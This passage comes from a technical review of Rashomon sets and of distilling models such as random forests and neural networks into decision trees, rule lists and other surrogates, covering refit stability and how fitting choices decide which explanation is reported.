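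Heile and colleagues compared PRAXIS with exact lists of trees on 22 data sets, at depth five and a tolerance of 3%. On each one, it recovered at least 98% of the trees on average. On COMPAS, this time coded as 44 inputs, PRAXIS took 0.09 seconds, compared with 7 for SORTeD and 65 for TreeFARMS. On a customer churn data set with 472 inputs, it took 35 seconds, compared with about 34 hours for SORTeD. It also finished in 40 minutes on a physics data set with 11 million records, which no other method could do within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory. There is no exact list for the physics data set, so PRAXIS's coverage there is an extrapolation.

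All three programs are for trees, which are discrete and can be listed. Models with continuous weights have infinitely many near-optimal versions, so they have to be sampled instead. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) proposes a sampler that accepts any reference model and any loss. It aims for a small sample whose members differ as much as possible in the importance they give each input. On one synthetic task and five real data sets, the sample covered at least as wide a range of explanations as an exhaustive list did, with up to about 100 times fewer models than TreeFARMS. If that holds up more widely, it suggests that most members of a large set add little to the range of explanations. The sampler doesn't show how many members there are, or what share of them gives a particular explanation.

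### When the labels come from a teacher

These programs were built for labelled data, and the experiments above use recorded outcomes such as rearrest, but the algorithms work with labels from any source. An analyst can put the teacher's answers in the label column, run TreeFARMS or one of its successors on the pseudo-data, and get a list of near-optimal surrogates, with error measured as disagreement with the teacher. Using the teacher's answers as labels does change several things.

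The tolerance becomes tighter. If an eight-leaf tree matches the teacher perfectly, its objective is 0.04 with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, and a 10% tolerance sets the threshold at 0.044. Another eight-leaf tree may disagree with the teacher on at most 0.4% of inputs, and a nine-leaf tree is excluded even if it matches perfectly. In the noisy example above, where the best objective is 0.325, the same 10% tolerance allows 3.25 percentage points of extra error. An analyst who reuses settings from labelled data may get a much smaller set for this reason alone.

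Coding the inputs can also reintroduce noise, even though a teacher never gives two answers to one input. TreeFARMS, SORTeD and PRAXIS accept only yes-or-no inputs, so users must first cut ages and incomes into ranges. The COMPAS coding that Xin and colleagues used records age only as whether a person is under 21, 23, 26 or 46, so two otherwise identical people aged 27 and 44 have the same record. If the teacher treats them differently, the surrogate's training data contains identical records with contradictory labels, which bring back the unavoidable errors in the lower bound. Finer ranges reduce the problem but multiply the number of candidate trees.

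The analyst now chooses the number of records, so speed on large tables matters more than it does for most real data. Heile and colleagues prove that, with their default heuristic, the time PRAXIS needs per tree grows at most linearly with the number of records. Going from 10,000 queries to a million should therefore take at most about a hundred times as long per tree.

Most of this work scores yes-or-no decisions, while many teachers output a probability. Arslan and colleagues also list near-optimal regression trees, which predict numbers and are scored by squared error. Regression trees seem the natural choice when the teacher's confidence matters as well as its decision.

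### The Rashomon ratio

A raw count is hard to compare across problems, because it depends on how many candidates there were. Semenova, Rudin and Parr, in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define the Rashomon ratio as the share of the model class that is near-optimal:

$$\text{Rashomon ratio}=\frac{\text{size of the Rashomon set}}{\text{size of the model class}}.$$

The size of a Rashomon set is a count for discrete models and a volume in parameter space for continuous ones. The Rashomon ratio is the chance that a model picked uniformly at random from the class would be good enough. For trees this ratio is typically tiny. Heile and colleagues, citing Semenova, Rudin and Parr, report that even large Rashomon sets make up only about $10^{-37}$ percent of the class when five percentage points of extra error are allowed.

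Even a tiny share of the possible trees can be a huge number, and you can't tell from either figure how many different explanations there are. For example, suppose we imitate the diagonal teacher with a single split at cut-off $t$. The loss is $0.25+(t-0.5)^2$ whichever input we split on, so with a tolerance of 0.01, any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 is near-optimal. If cut-offs come in steps of 0.001, there are 999 possible splits per input, or 1,998 altogether. Of these, 402 (about 20%) are near-optimal.

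If the steps are made ten times finer, the set grows roughly tenfold, to 4,002 splits, and the ratio stays at about 20%. If we instead keep the original steps and add eight independent inputs that the teacher ignores, the set still has 402 members, because no split on the new inputs comes close to the best. But the class becomes five times as large, so the ratio falls to about 4%. In every case, the set contains the same two accounts of the teacher, one based on $x_1$ and one on $x_2$.

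The ratio is useful for its original purpose, since a high value means that good models are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how much those models disagree. Semenova and colleagues saw it rise when analysts moved to simpler model classes.

### Different trees, one function

Some members of a set look different but make identical predictions. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) give the smallest example in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*. If a network approves a loan only when the applicant has a steady income and no recent default, one tree can ask about income first, reject everyone who answers no, and ask the rest about defaults. Another can ask about defaults first and then about income. The two trees belong to different structure classes but give the same answer for every possible applicant. McTavish and colleagues call this predictive equivalence.

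The order of the questions is arbitrary here, but it affects what a reader concludes. Some measures of importance credit each question with how much it reduces the mix of approvals and rejections in the group that reaches it (the Gini impurity, which for a share $p$ of approvals equals $2p(1-p)$). If the four combinations of answers are equally common, the impurity starts at 0.375. Asking about income first lowers it to 0.25, a credit of 0.125, and the question about defaults removes the remaining 0.25. In the other tree the credits are reversed. An analyst who reports that defaults matter twice as much to the network as income would be reporting the result of a random choice by the fitting program. Measures that scramble an input and record how the outputs change don't have this problem, because both trees have the same outputs.

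To count the duplicates, McTavish and colleagues turned each tree into a minimal logical formula (here, "income AND no default") and compared the formulas. They applied this to the sets that TreeFARMS found on four data sets, and averaged the counts over repeated runs:

| Data set | Trees in the set | Without trivial redundancies | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
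| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Between 8% and 20% of the trees were distinct functions, and the rest were the same functions drawn as different trees. That still leaves over two thousand distinct functions for COMPAS, so duplicates explain only part of the non-uniqueness. Duplicates also distort any statistic that averages over the set, because a function that can be drawn as fifty trees is counted fifty times.

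Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object to the method. Finding a minimal formula can take exponential time for some trees. A function can also have several minimal formulas, so the comparison is reliable only if the program always picks the same one, which they argue most programming languages don't guarantee. The program might therefore report two equivalent trees as different, but never two different trees as equivalent, so the last column of the table is if anything too high. For small trees, neither problem is likely to change the results much.

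Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that testing whether two trees are the same function doesn't require the formulas and can be done in time polynomial in the size of the trees. One simple way is to pair each root-to-leaf path in one tree with each path in the other. If some input could follow both paths in a pair and the two leaves disagree, the trees are different functions. Otherwise, they are the same. Two trees of depth three have at most 64 pairs to check.

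Two trees should count as different only if they disagree on some input that can occur. When several yes-or-no columns come from one number, such as age, some combinations are impossible. For example, nobody is under 21 but not under 26. A test that treats the columns as unrelated could count two trees as different because they disagree on an impossible combination.

### Four levels of sameness

Different functions can be similar enough that a reader would draw the same conclusions from them. Whether two surrogates count as the same explanation depends on what one compares, and at least four comparisons are reasonable.

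Under the strictest standard, two surrogates are the same only if all their parameters match, including cut-offs, weights and leaf values. This is usually too strict. By this measure, the diagonal teacher has 402 near-optimal explanations at a step of 0.001.

Compared by *structure*, two surrogates are the same if they belong to the same structure class, the unit Zhou and colleagues use to test stability. Differences in cut-offs no longer matter, but the two loan trees still count as different.

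Two surrogates have the same *input reliance* if scrambling any given input worsens their fit by the same amount. The loan trees are identical by this measure. However, it leaves out the direction of an effect. When the earlier teacher $x_1+x_2$ has inputs correlated at 0.99, scrambling $x_2$ raises the loss of the exact surrogate (1, 1) by 2.00 and that of (3, −1) by 1.96. The two rely on $x_2$ almost equally, though increasing $x_2$ raises the first surrogate's output and lowers the second's. Their reliance differs substantially only on $x_1$, where scrambling raises the loss by 2.00 for (1, 1) and 17.88 for (3, −1).

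Two surrogates can be considered the same if they also agree on inputs unlike those used for fitting. This criterion matters to anyone using a surrogate to predict how the teacher will treat unusual cases. Its strongest form is predictive equivalence, which requires agreement on every possible input.

Passing one test doesn't imply passing another, except that surrogates with the same structure and the same parameters agree on everything, and surrogates that agree on every input must also have the same reliance. Some pairs of surrogates show the combinations:

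| Pair | Parameters | Structure | Input reliance | Outputs beyond the fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, with an income cut-off of 30,000 or 30,100 | differ | same | nearly same | nearly same |
| Income first or defaults first | differ | differ | same | same |
| (1, 1) and (2, 0) for correlated inputs | differ | differ | differ | differ |
| Two additive models whose age curves coincide up to 65 and part above it, fitted on people under 65 | differ | same | same | differ |

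Xin and colleagues mapped the Monk2 set in three ways that roughly correspond to some of these levels. They used a tolerance of 20% and kept only the best tree for each combination of inputs. They compared trees by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, by how many records they predicted differently, and by which inputs they used. Trees with many different first questions were near-optimal, although people often expect good trees to share a first question because it carries most of the information. The ten best trees were scattered across the map and had quite different structures. The distance between predictions covers only the records in the data, so it doesn't measure how the trees would differ on new kinds of input.

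Equally good models can look much less varied when they are compared by which inputs they rely on. In *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, Kaden, Karimi and colleagues trained 100 very small neural networks to predict diabetes, wheat variety and adrenal tumours. They kept the networks with about average accuracy and grouped them by which inputs mattered most. Each data set gave only two or three groups, few enough for an expert to examine each and judge which is plausible.

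But the grouping depended heavily on the measure of importance. One measure used Shapley values, which divide a prediction fairly among the inputs, and the other came directly from the network's weights. Both measures gave two or three groups of networks, but the groupings hardly matched. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance, their agreement was 0.26 for diabetes, 0.09 for wheat and 0.07 for tumours.

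## How much do distilled trees and rule lists change from one fit to the next?

Most analysts who distil a network into a tree fit just one and never list the other near-optimal trees. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for querying explanations, gives a typical example in which a few lines of Python train a small neural network, collect its predictions on the training records and fit a single tree of depth three to them. Repeating the last step on newly generated inputs might produce a different tree. The chance of getting the same structure again is called refit stability. It is easier to measure than the size of a Rashomon set because it only requires running the usual fitting program a hundred times and counting the different trees.

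### Why one changed split changes the rest

Standard programs grow trees greedily. Starting with all the pseudo-data, the program tries every possible question ("is age above 40?", "is age above 41?", and so on for each input) and scores each one by how well it separates the teacher's outputs. It keeps the question with the best score, divides the data accordingly and repeats the search in each part. It never changes an earlier question.

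Suppose income and postcode score almost equally at the root of a tree that imitates a lending network, so income scores higher on one batch of pseudo-data and postcode on the next. Depending on which is chosen, the program searches for its second question separately among richer and poorer applicants, or separately among applicants from two sets of neighbourhoods. These groups differ, so the best second question will probably differ too, and then the third. *Distillation Decision Tree* (Lu and Lee, 2022) describes this as variance that grows as it passes down the tree. Even a small shift in the root's cut-off can change which input the program picks two levels below.

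A tree can also change often even when each of its splits rarely does. A tree with five levels of splits has up to 31 of them. If each split in a tree with all 31 came out the same in 95% of refits, independently of the others, the whole tree would come out the same in only about 20% of refits ($0.95^{31} \approx 0.20$).

Solvers that search for the best whole tree avoid this cascade, and they can also enforce constraints, such as never letting a higher income lower the score, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out. But they can still switch between two nearly tied trees from one fit to the next.

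### Testing one split at a time

*Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) addresses the tendency of distilled trees to change between fits by using the teacher to label as much extra data as needed. At each node, the program keeps generating pseudo-data until the winning split would probably win again on a fresh batch.

They score a split by the Gini impurity that remains after it, averaged over the two sides, so lower is better. Take two candidate splits and score both on the same $n$ pseudo-points. The observed difference between their scores, $\hat\Delta$, approximately follows a normal distribution when $n$ is large:

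$$\hat\Delta\sim N\!\left(\Delta,\ \frac{v}{n}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference and $v$ measures how noisy the comparison is. A second batch of the same size would give another difference, $\hat\Delta^*$, with its own error. Since both batches are subject to error, the variance doubles when we predict the second from the first:

$$\hat\Delta^*\mid\hat\Delta\ \sim\ N\!\left(\hat\Delta,\ \frac{2v}{n}\right).$$

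The chance that the second batch reverses the choice is then

$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\hat\Delta|\sqrt n}{\sqrt{2v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

If $p$ is above a limit $\alpha$, the program draws more points. The number of standard errors that separate the two splits grows with $\sqrt n$, so the sample size it needs is about

$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2,$$

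where $Z_p$ is the number of standard errors that corresponds to a chance of $p$. For example, suppose 10,000 points give a 20% chance of reversal and the limit is 10%. Then $Z_{0.2}=0.84$ and $Z_{0.1}=1.28$, so the program needs about 23,000 points. The estimated difference changes as new points arrive, so this usually takes a few rounds.

Any of the many candidate splits could overtake the leading one. The chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so the program requires that sum to be below $\alpha$. This is cautious, because splits with neighbouring cut-offs tend to score well or badly together. To keep the list of candidates short, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker allow only cut-offs suggested by the original training records, and they drop clearly poor ones along the way. Some splits are too close to separate with a reasonable number of points, so the program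 stops at a maximum number and takes whichever split is ahead. If two splits tie exactly, no number of points is enough, which Lu and Lee call oscillation.

The first test of the method used artificial data with five inputs, produced by a process that was nearly a tree. The teacher was a random forest of 100 trees, and Zhou, Zhou and Hooker distilled this one forest 100 times into a tree with five layers. The structure varied when the program could draw up to 10,000 or 100,000 points per node, and was the same every time only when the limit was a million. The distilled trees agreed with their forests on about 95% of inputs on average, and a higher limit did not improve this significantly, so the trees that varied must have been about equally faithful.

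They also distilled a forest trained on 836 patients' answers to an 88-question screening tool for severe depression. The tree uses at most five questions per patient and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time, so a psychiatrist could use it by hand. With up to 500,000 pseudo-points per split, 86 of 100 refits produced the same tree. Some splits still reached that limit, even though the original dataset was small.

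The supplement covers eight data sets, again with random forests as teachers. For comparison, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker also fitted trees to a single batch of pseudo-data nine times the size of the training set, more than earlier researchers had used. They counted two trees as the same only if both the inputs and the cut-offs matched.

| Data set | Inputs | One fixed batch: different trees in 100 refits | One fixed batch: most common tree | Adaptive sampling: different trees | Adaptive sampling: most common tree |
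|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 88 | 100 | 1 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 99 | 2 | 6 | 69 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 70 | 7 | 41 | 13 |
| Climate model crashes | 18 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 86 |
| Abalone | 10 | 93 | 4 | 14 | 26 |
| Fetal heart monitoring | 30 | 100 | 1 | 9 | 68 |
| Red wine | 11 | 100 | 1 | 26 | 18 |
| White wine | 11 | 100 | 1 | 25 | 30 |

On five of the eight data sets, using a fixed batch produced a different tree every time. The trees agreed with their forests roughly 80% of the time, whichever method produced them. Adaptive sampling made the trees more repeatable on every data set, but by varying amounts. On white wine, two trees came up 30 and 28 times, so neither was clearly the most common. The car data have the fewest inputs but gave the least repeatable trees, so a small number of inputs doesn't guarantee stability.

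Whether this instability matters depends on what the tree is for. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker point out that if the tree replaces the forest and makes the predictions itself, it explains those predictions even if its structure is partly due to chance. They ask for reproducibility when the tree is meant to describe the forest.

### Testing whole surrogates

The split test works only for trees grown one split at a time. The test by Zhou, Xu and Hooker compares finished surrogates, so it works for any kind.

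The program starts with 1,000 pseudo-points and generates a pool of candidates. For trees, it fits 100 trees to separate batches of pseudo-data. For falling rule lists, in which the risk can only go down from one rule to the next, it samples lists from a statistical model of which lists are plausible. For symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, it evolves a population of 10,000 formulas and keeps the ones that fit best. The program then groups the candidates into structure classes and takes the best member of each. It compares the overall winner with every other class and adds up the chances of reversal, as before. If the total is above 5%, it calculates a larger sample size and starts again with new candidates, up to a limit of 100,000 points.

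Let $d$ be the gap in average loss between the leader and one rival, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that gap from one input to the next. The leader is safe from that rival when

$$n>\frac{2Z_\alpha^2\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

For a 5% chance of reversal, $Z_\alpha=1.645$. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a loss that counts mismatches with the teacher, the two surrogates disagree with each other on about 1% of inputs. A gap of $d=0.001$ then means that the leader matches the teacher on 55% of those disagreements and the rival on 45%, and the formula gives about 54,000 points. If $d=0.0001$, the split is 50.5% to 49.5% and the formula gives about 5.4 million points, because the number required grows a hundredfold each time the gap shrinks tenfold.

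More rivals also require more points. With 50 equally close rivals, each can be allowed only a 0.1% chance of overtaking the leader, so $Z$ rises to 3.09 and settling the gap of 0.001 takes about 191,000 points. With the limit of 100,000 points, the smallest gap that can be settled against one rival is about 0.0007.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker tested this on the 961 breast lesions and on 569 tissue samples described by measurements of cell nuclei, such as radius and area. They trained one random forest on each data set, kept it fixed and ran the distillation 100 times. The figures are the share of refits that gave the most common structure, first with 1,000 points and then with as many as the test required.

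| Surrogate | Lesions, 1,000 points | Lesions, after the test | Cell nuclei, 1,000 points | Cell nuclei, after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, depth three | 44% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| Falling rule list, up to three rules | 21% | 94% | 33% | 100% |
| Formula | 66% | 83% | 48% | 95% |

The improvement is large, but an analyst who had used only 1,000 points could have been wrong about which structure would come out most often. The most common rule list for the lesions first picked out patients aged 60 or over with an ill-defined margin, and then lesions with an irregular shape, as in the list quoted at the outset with a malignancy risk of 90.20% in its first line. A list with those two rules in the opposite order came out in 19% of refits. After the test, the reversed list came out 94% of the time, and the list that had been most common came out once in 100. The two lists differ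 only in how they divide lesions that meet at least one of these conditions, but a doctor who read them would get a different idea of what the forest uses first.

The method failed to stabilise trees of depth seven on the cell data, because so many of them matched the forest about equally well that it would have needed an infeasible number of points. It also needs a broad pool of candidates, since it can only choose among the structures in that pool. Ten candidates were enough for trees, but formulas needed about 10,000. Drawing each input independently of the others made trees of depth three more stable, because such data are more spread out and separate the candidates better, though they include the unrealistic cases described earlier.

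Zhou, Xu and Hooker also fitted approximation trees of depth three to both data sets. The most common structure appeared in 80% of refits on the lesion data but only 14% on the cell data. They suspect that a method whose later choices depend on earlier ones controls the total error less well. The 2018 paper, however, reported 69% on breast cancer data, with deeper trees and a stricter definition of "the same tree". It allowed five times as many points and generated pseudo-data differently, which may account for much of the difference. Refit stability depends on the teacher, the sampling method, the type of surrogate and the number of points allowed, and it may be quite different if any of these changes.

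### Local surrogates and trees with models in their leaves

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the teacher on them and fits a short linear model that gives more weight to the closest copies. Different random copies can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) applied the same kind of test to LIME. It adds inputs to the linear model one by one and draws enough copies to make each choice repeatable. In the comparison by Zhou, Xu and Hooker, S-LIME selected the same five inputs in the same order in 93% of runs on the cell data and 55% on the lesion data. On the lesion data, the first three inputs always matched.

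*GLIME* (2023) proves that LIME's weights approach a fixed limit as the number of copies grows. The number of copies it proves sufficient contains a factor of $2^{4d}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so each extra feature multiplies that number by at least 16. Fewer may be enough in practice.

A surrogate can also be stable because it is too inflexible to change. One that always predicts the teacher's average output, for example, is perfectly stable but explains nothing. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) compared three kinds of local surrogate: a linear model, an ordinary decision tree and a neural decision tree, which is trained as a whole instead of split by split. Across repeated runs, most explanations from all three had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is identical. Their fidelity varied far more. On one diabetes data set, the $R^2$ was 0.92 for the neural tree,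 0.89 for the linear model and 0.56 for the ordinary tree. The paper attributes near-perfect stability partly to inflexible surrogates.

*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) studies trees that have a small linear model in each leaf instead of a single prediction. In such a tree, price might rise with floor area at one rate in cities and at another in villages. The paper compares four methods for growing these trees, SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree, over 100 runs on artificial data. Its main measure of stability is the Rand index, the share of record pairs that two trees either both put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. It also measures how much the number of leaves varied.

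No program was the most stable in every case. When two numerical inputs interacted smoothly and the teacher was XGBoost (a large set of trees that correct one another's errors), SLIM's trees had between 8 and 17 leaves at one setting, and MOB's had between 11 and 15. Both explained about 99.1% of the variation in the teacher's output on new records, so one reader might get a tree twice as large as another's with almost the same fidelity. When the data consisted of four clear subgroups, SLIM and GUIDE produced exactly four leaves every time at the same setting, because they split on the inputs that defined the groups. MOB and CTree split on a different input and needed many more leaves, and their leaf counts varied a lot. Herbinger and colleagues therefore recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB and CTree for smooth interactions. Each run apparently used new data and a newly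 trained teacher, so some of the variation in these figures may come from the teacher rather than the surrogate.

### When the teacher changes too

More queries to the teacher remove only one of the two sources of variation described at the outset, the pseudo-data. They can't show how a retrained teacher would behave, and Zhou, Xu and Hooker call the variation from retraining irreducible without more training data.

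For random forests, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker offer a partial remedy. They estimate how much a forest's predictions would vary if it had been trained on other data, and use this to decide how deep a distilled tree should go. They split a node only if the forest's predictions within it differ by more than this variation would explain, because otherwise the split would only describe quirks of that particular forest. On artificial data with a single true step, the test allowed the first split in 497 of 500 cases and never allowed another. On the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 splits that they list passed at the 5% level, and the tree reached its maximum depth while there was still signal to split on. They did not examine whether a retrained forest would lead to a different tree.

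*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) makes the same separation in a theorem about local linear surrogates. The theorem bounds how much changing one training outcome can affect the probability that the surrogate selects a given input. The bound is simpler if the teacher is pretrained, so that its predictions don't depend on these training records. Otherwise, the change can also affect the surrogate through the teacher's predictions.

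Neural networks may vary more than forests when retrained, because they start from random weights. In one simulation in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026), about 75% of pairs of random seeds gave estimates that differed by more than 0.1. Averaging many networks, each trained on part of the data, removed differences of that size. But an analyst who distilled the average would be explaining that average, not the network a bank or hospital uses.

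The distilled tree can also change with the type of teacher model. Lu and Lee trained a random forest and a support vector machine (a model that compares each new case with selected training cases) on the same 506 records of Boston-area house prices, and distilled each into a tree. Both trees had the residents' social status and the number of rooms among their three most important inputs, but the other was air pollution for the forest and crime for the support vector machine. Lu and Lee regard both explanations as valid and suggest that an estate agent could show the first to a client who cares about the environment and the second to one who worries about safety. This is odd advice for explaining what drives house prices, since the client's interests are not evidence about that. As explanations of how each model works, the trees do not conflict, because they describe different models.

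All the refit counts above for fixed teachers come from random forests, mostly in work that is several years old. The two tests by Hooker and his colleagues work with any type of teacher, but the number of points they need varies with the teacher because it depends on the gaps between candidates. The trees in a forest test one input at a time, as a distilled tree does, but a neural network can combine inputs freely, so the percentages may not carry over to neural networks.

 

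The percentages could be lower for networks, which need their own refit experiments. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) avoids the problem with a neural teacher by fixing the order of the tree's questions. It distils a language model that supervises another system, and the questions follow the order of the checks in the model's prompt. The tree gets deeper only when the model's answer contradicts an existing rule. A new batch of cases can't swap the tree's first two questions, but their order reflects how someone wrote the prompt and is not evidence of what the model weighs most.

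### A stable winner can win by almost nothing

The lesion trees of Zhou, Xu and Hooker had a refit stability of 100% after the test, but the trees that the winner displaced suggest that this is not strong evidence for one explanation. With 1,000 points, the most common tree (44% of refits) split first on irregular shape and then on a circumscribed, or sharply bounded, margin. The third most common (18%) made the same two splits in the opposite order. Both orders sort the lesions into the same four groups, and both trees then use the same third split within each group. Apart from sampling error in the leaves, the two trees are the same function, like the two loan trees that split on income and defaults in different orders.

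The second and fourth most common trees (20% and 9%) also compute the same function as each other. They differ from the first pair in only one question, which asks about ages 45 to 60 instead of 30 to 45. So these four structures, which made up 91% of the refits, compute only two functions, and those are nearly alike. After the test, every refit put irregular shape first. Presumably irregular shape scores slightly better at the root, so a greedy program with enough data picks it every time. Fidelity can't explain the choice, because the tree with the questions swapped has the same fidelity.

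On the cell data, 94% of the stabilised trees split first on the largest radius, and the other 6% split first on the largest perimeter. Because the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus are almost the same measurement, a report that the forest "relies mainly on radius" would be highly repeatable but too specific.

Voting across repeated fits can make a split look firmly established even when its input has only a slight advantage. Lu and Lee stabilise a tree by fitting each split about 100 times on fresh pseudo-data and keeping the most common result. In their simulation, eight of nine splits used the same input in every fit, and the ninth used the same input in 97% of fits, so the vote hardly mattered. But suppose income beats postcode in only 52% of single fits. Income would win a vote among 100 fits about 65% of the time, and a vote among 10,000 practically always. The published tree would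 then be almost perfectly stable, even though income would still win only 52% of single fits.

The sample-size formula has the same consequence. Suppose one tree matches the teacher on 95.00% of inputs, another matches it on 94.99%, and the two trees disagree with each other on 1%. With 5.4 million pseudo-points, more than 95% of refits will select the first tree, but the second is still in the Rashomon set for any tolerance above 0.0001. Similarly, a solver that finds the best tree for the COMPAS records returns the same tree on every run, even though Xin and colleagues counted about 265,000 others within 10% of it.

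Low refit stability is more informative. If a hundred refits on large batches give 25 different trees with about the same fidelity, as with the white wine data, then there are at least 25 near-optimal trees, minus any that compute the same function with their splits in a different order. The total may be far higher, because refitting finds only trees that rank first on some batch of pseudo-data.

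## How does the fitting procedure decide which surrogate is reported?

A fitting program returns one surrogate even when thousands are about equally faithful, so every program must have some way of choosing among them. The choice may depend on a penalty, a size limit, the search order, the inputs on which the analyst queries the teacher, or a random seed. Analysts tend to treat these as technical settings, but they can determine which inputs a reader believes the network relies on.

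### Penalties and size limits

In the earlier example, the teacher is $x_1+x_2$, the inputs are correlated at 0.99, and the surrogate is $ax_1+bx_2$. Without a penalty, the loss $L(a,b)$ has a single minimum at (1, 1). Adding a penalty moves the minimum in a direction that depends on the penalty.

A squared penalty adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Minimising $L+0.4(a^2+b^2)$ gives both weights the value $3.98/4.78=0.83$. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal ($1^2+1^2=2$, but $2^2+0^2=4$), so this penalty splits the weight evenly between inputs that move together.

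Limiting the surrogate to one input has the opposite effect. The best one-input surrogates are $1.99x_1$ and $1.99x_2$. Each explains 99.5% of the variation in the teacher's output, so which one is reported depends on chance, as it did with the diagonal teacher's two splits.

An absolute-value penalty, known as the lasso, charges for the size of each weight without squaring it. It can set weights to exactly zero, so analysts often use it to get short explanations. With a strength of 0.4, the analyst minimises $L+0.4(|a|+|b|)$. As long as both weights are positive, the minimum satisfies

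$$2(a-1)+1.98(b-1)+0.4=0,\qquad 1.98(a-1)+2(b-1)+0.4=0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $a=b$, and then $3.98(a-1)=-0.4$, so both weights are 0.90. The loss is 0.040, or 1% of the teacher's variance of 3.98.

Now suppose the penalty on $x_1$ is 10% higher, 0.44 instead of 0.4. The same subtraction gives $a-b=-2$, while the sum of the weights is about 1.79. That would make $a$ negative, which contradicts the assumption, so the minimum lies at $a=0$. With $a$ fixed at zero, the condition for $b$ is $2(b-1)-1.98+0.4=0$, so $b=1.79$. Raising $a$ slightly from zero would reduce the loss by 0.436 per unit and cost 0.44 in penalty, so it isn't worth it. The loss is

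$$1+0.79^2-1.98(0.79)=0.060,$$

or 1.5% of the teacher's variance.

| Rule | Surrogate $(a,b)$ | Teacher's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, strength 0.4 | (0.83, 0.83) | 97.2% |
| One input only | (1.99, 0) or (0, 1.99) | 99.5% |
| Absolute-value penalty, strength 0.4 | (0.90, 0.90) | 99.0% |
| The same, with $x_1$ charged 10% more | (0, 1.79) | 98.5% |

Changing an input's units can unintentionally increase the penalty on it. Suppose both inputs are lengths in yards and someone records $x_1$ in metres instead. The numbers get smaller, so the weight has to be 9.4% larger to have the same effect, and the penalty for that effect rises by 9.4%. In this example $x_1$ drops out of the surrogate once its penalty is about 9% higher, so switching to metres is just enough to remove it. Rescaling all inputs to the same spread before fitting avoids this problem, although the spread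 then depends on which points the analyst sampled.

The strength of the penalty also affects which surrogate is reported. With the same 10% extra penalty but a strength of 0.2, the surrogate keeps both inputs, with weights of 0.45 and 1.45. Parikh points out that people usually choose the strength by testing several values on held-out data, and that this often leaves a range of values that perform about equally well but keep different inputs.

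### The order of the search

The two loan trees that test income and defaults in different orders give the same answer for every applicant. Which one a greedy program picks depends on who applies. Suppose 60% of applicants have a steady income, 80% have no recent default, and the two are independent. Testing income first leaves an average Gini impurity of $0.6\times2(0.8)(0.2)=0.192$, while testing defaults first leaves $0.8\times2(0.6)(0.4)=0.384$, so the program puts income at the top. If the percentages were swapped, it would put defaults at the top, even though the network would be the same. In general, when a network requires two independent conditions, a greedy program first tests the one that fewer applicants meet.

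An exhaustive search scores whole trees, so the two trees tie, with three leaves and no errors each. If the search returns only one, the choice may depend only on the order of the columns in the data file.

Greedy fitting sometimes produces a less faithful tree than the best one available. Suppose a network outputs yes when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition alone helps predict the output. If a third input, which the network ignores, happens to match the output 60% of the time, a greedy program will split on it first. If the tree can be only two levels deep, its fidelity will be 60%, while a tree that splits on the two real conditions would reach 100%. Real cases are seldom this extreme, but Parikh, citing the experiments of Xin and colleagues, notes that CART, a standard greedy program, rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon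 set.

### The inputs the analyst draws

In the loan example, the distribution of inputs determined the first question in the tree. The distribution's effect is clearest in explanations of single predictions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including LIME, all fit a simple model to the teacher near one input. The methods differ only in how they generate nearby inputs and how they measure the mismatch. Suppose the teacher squares its single input and the analyst wants to explain its output at $x=1$. A method that uses only inputs very close to 1 correctly reports a slope of 2, while integrated gradients correctly reports 1, the average slope between 0 and 1.

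Han and colleagues also prove that no explanation is best everywhere. If the simple models can't match the teacher exactly, for any explanation that fits well on one set of nearby inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least the distance between the teacher and the class of simple models. They conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying the inputs is futile. Specifying the inputs and the loss determines the best fit, though the theorem doesn't rule out ties or near-ties.

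The loss also helps determine which surrogate is reported, because two surrogates can give almost the same probabilities and still make opposite decisions, as Li, Barnard and Deng point out in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024).

### The random seed

Many surrogates are trained by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In the correlated example, the loss is 199 times as sensitive to the sum of the weights as to their difference, so training corrects the sum almost at once and the difference very slowly.

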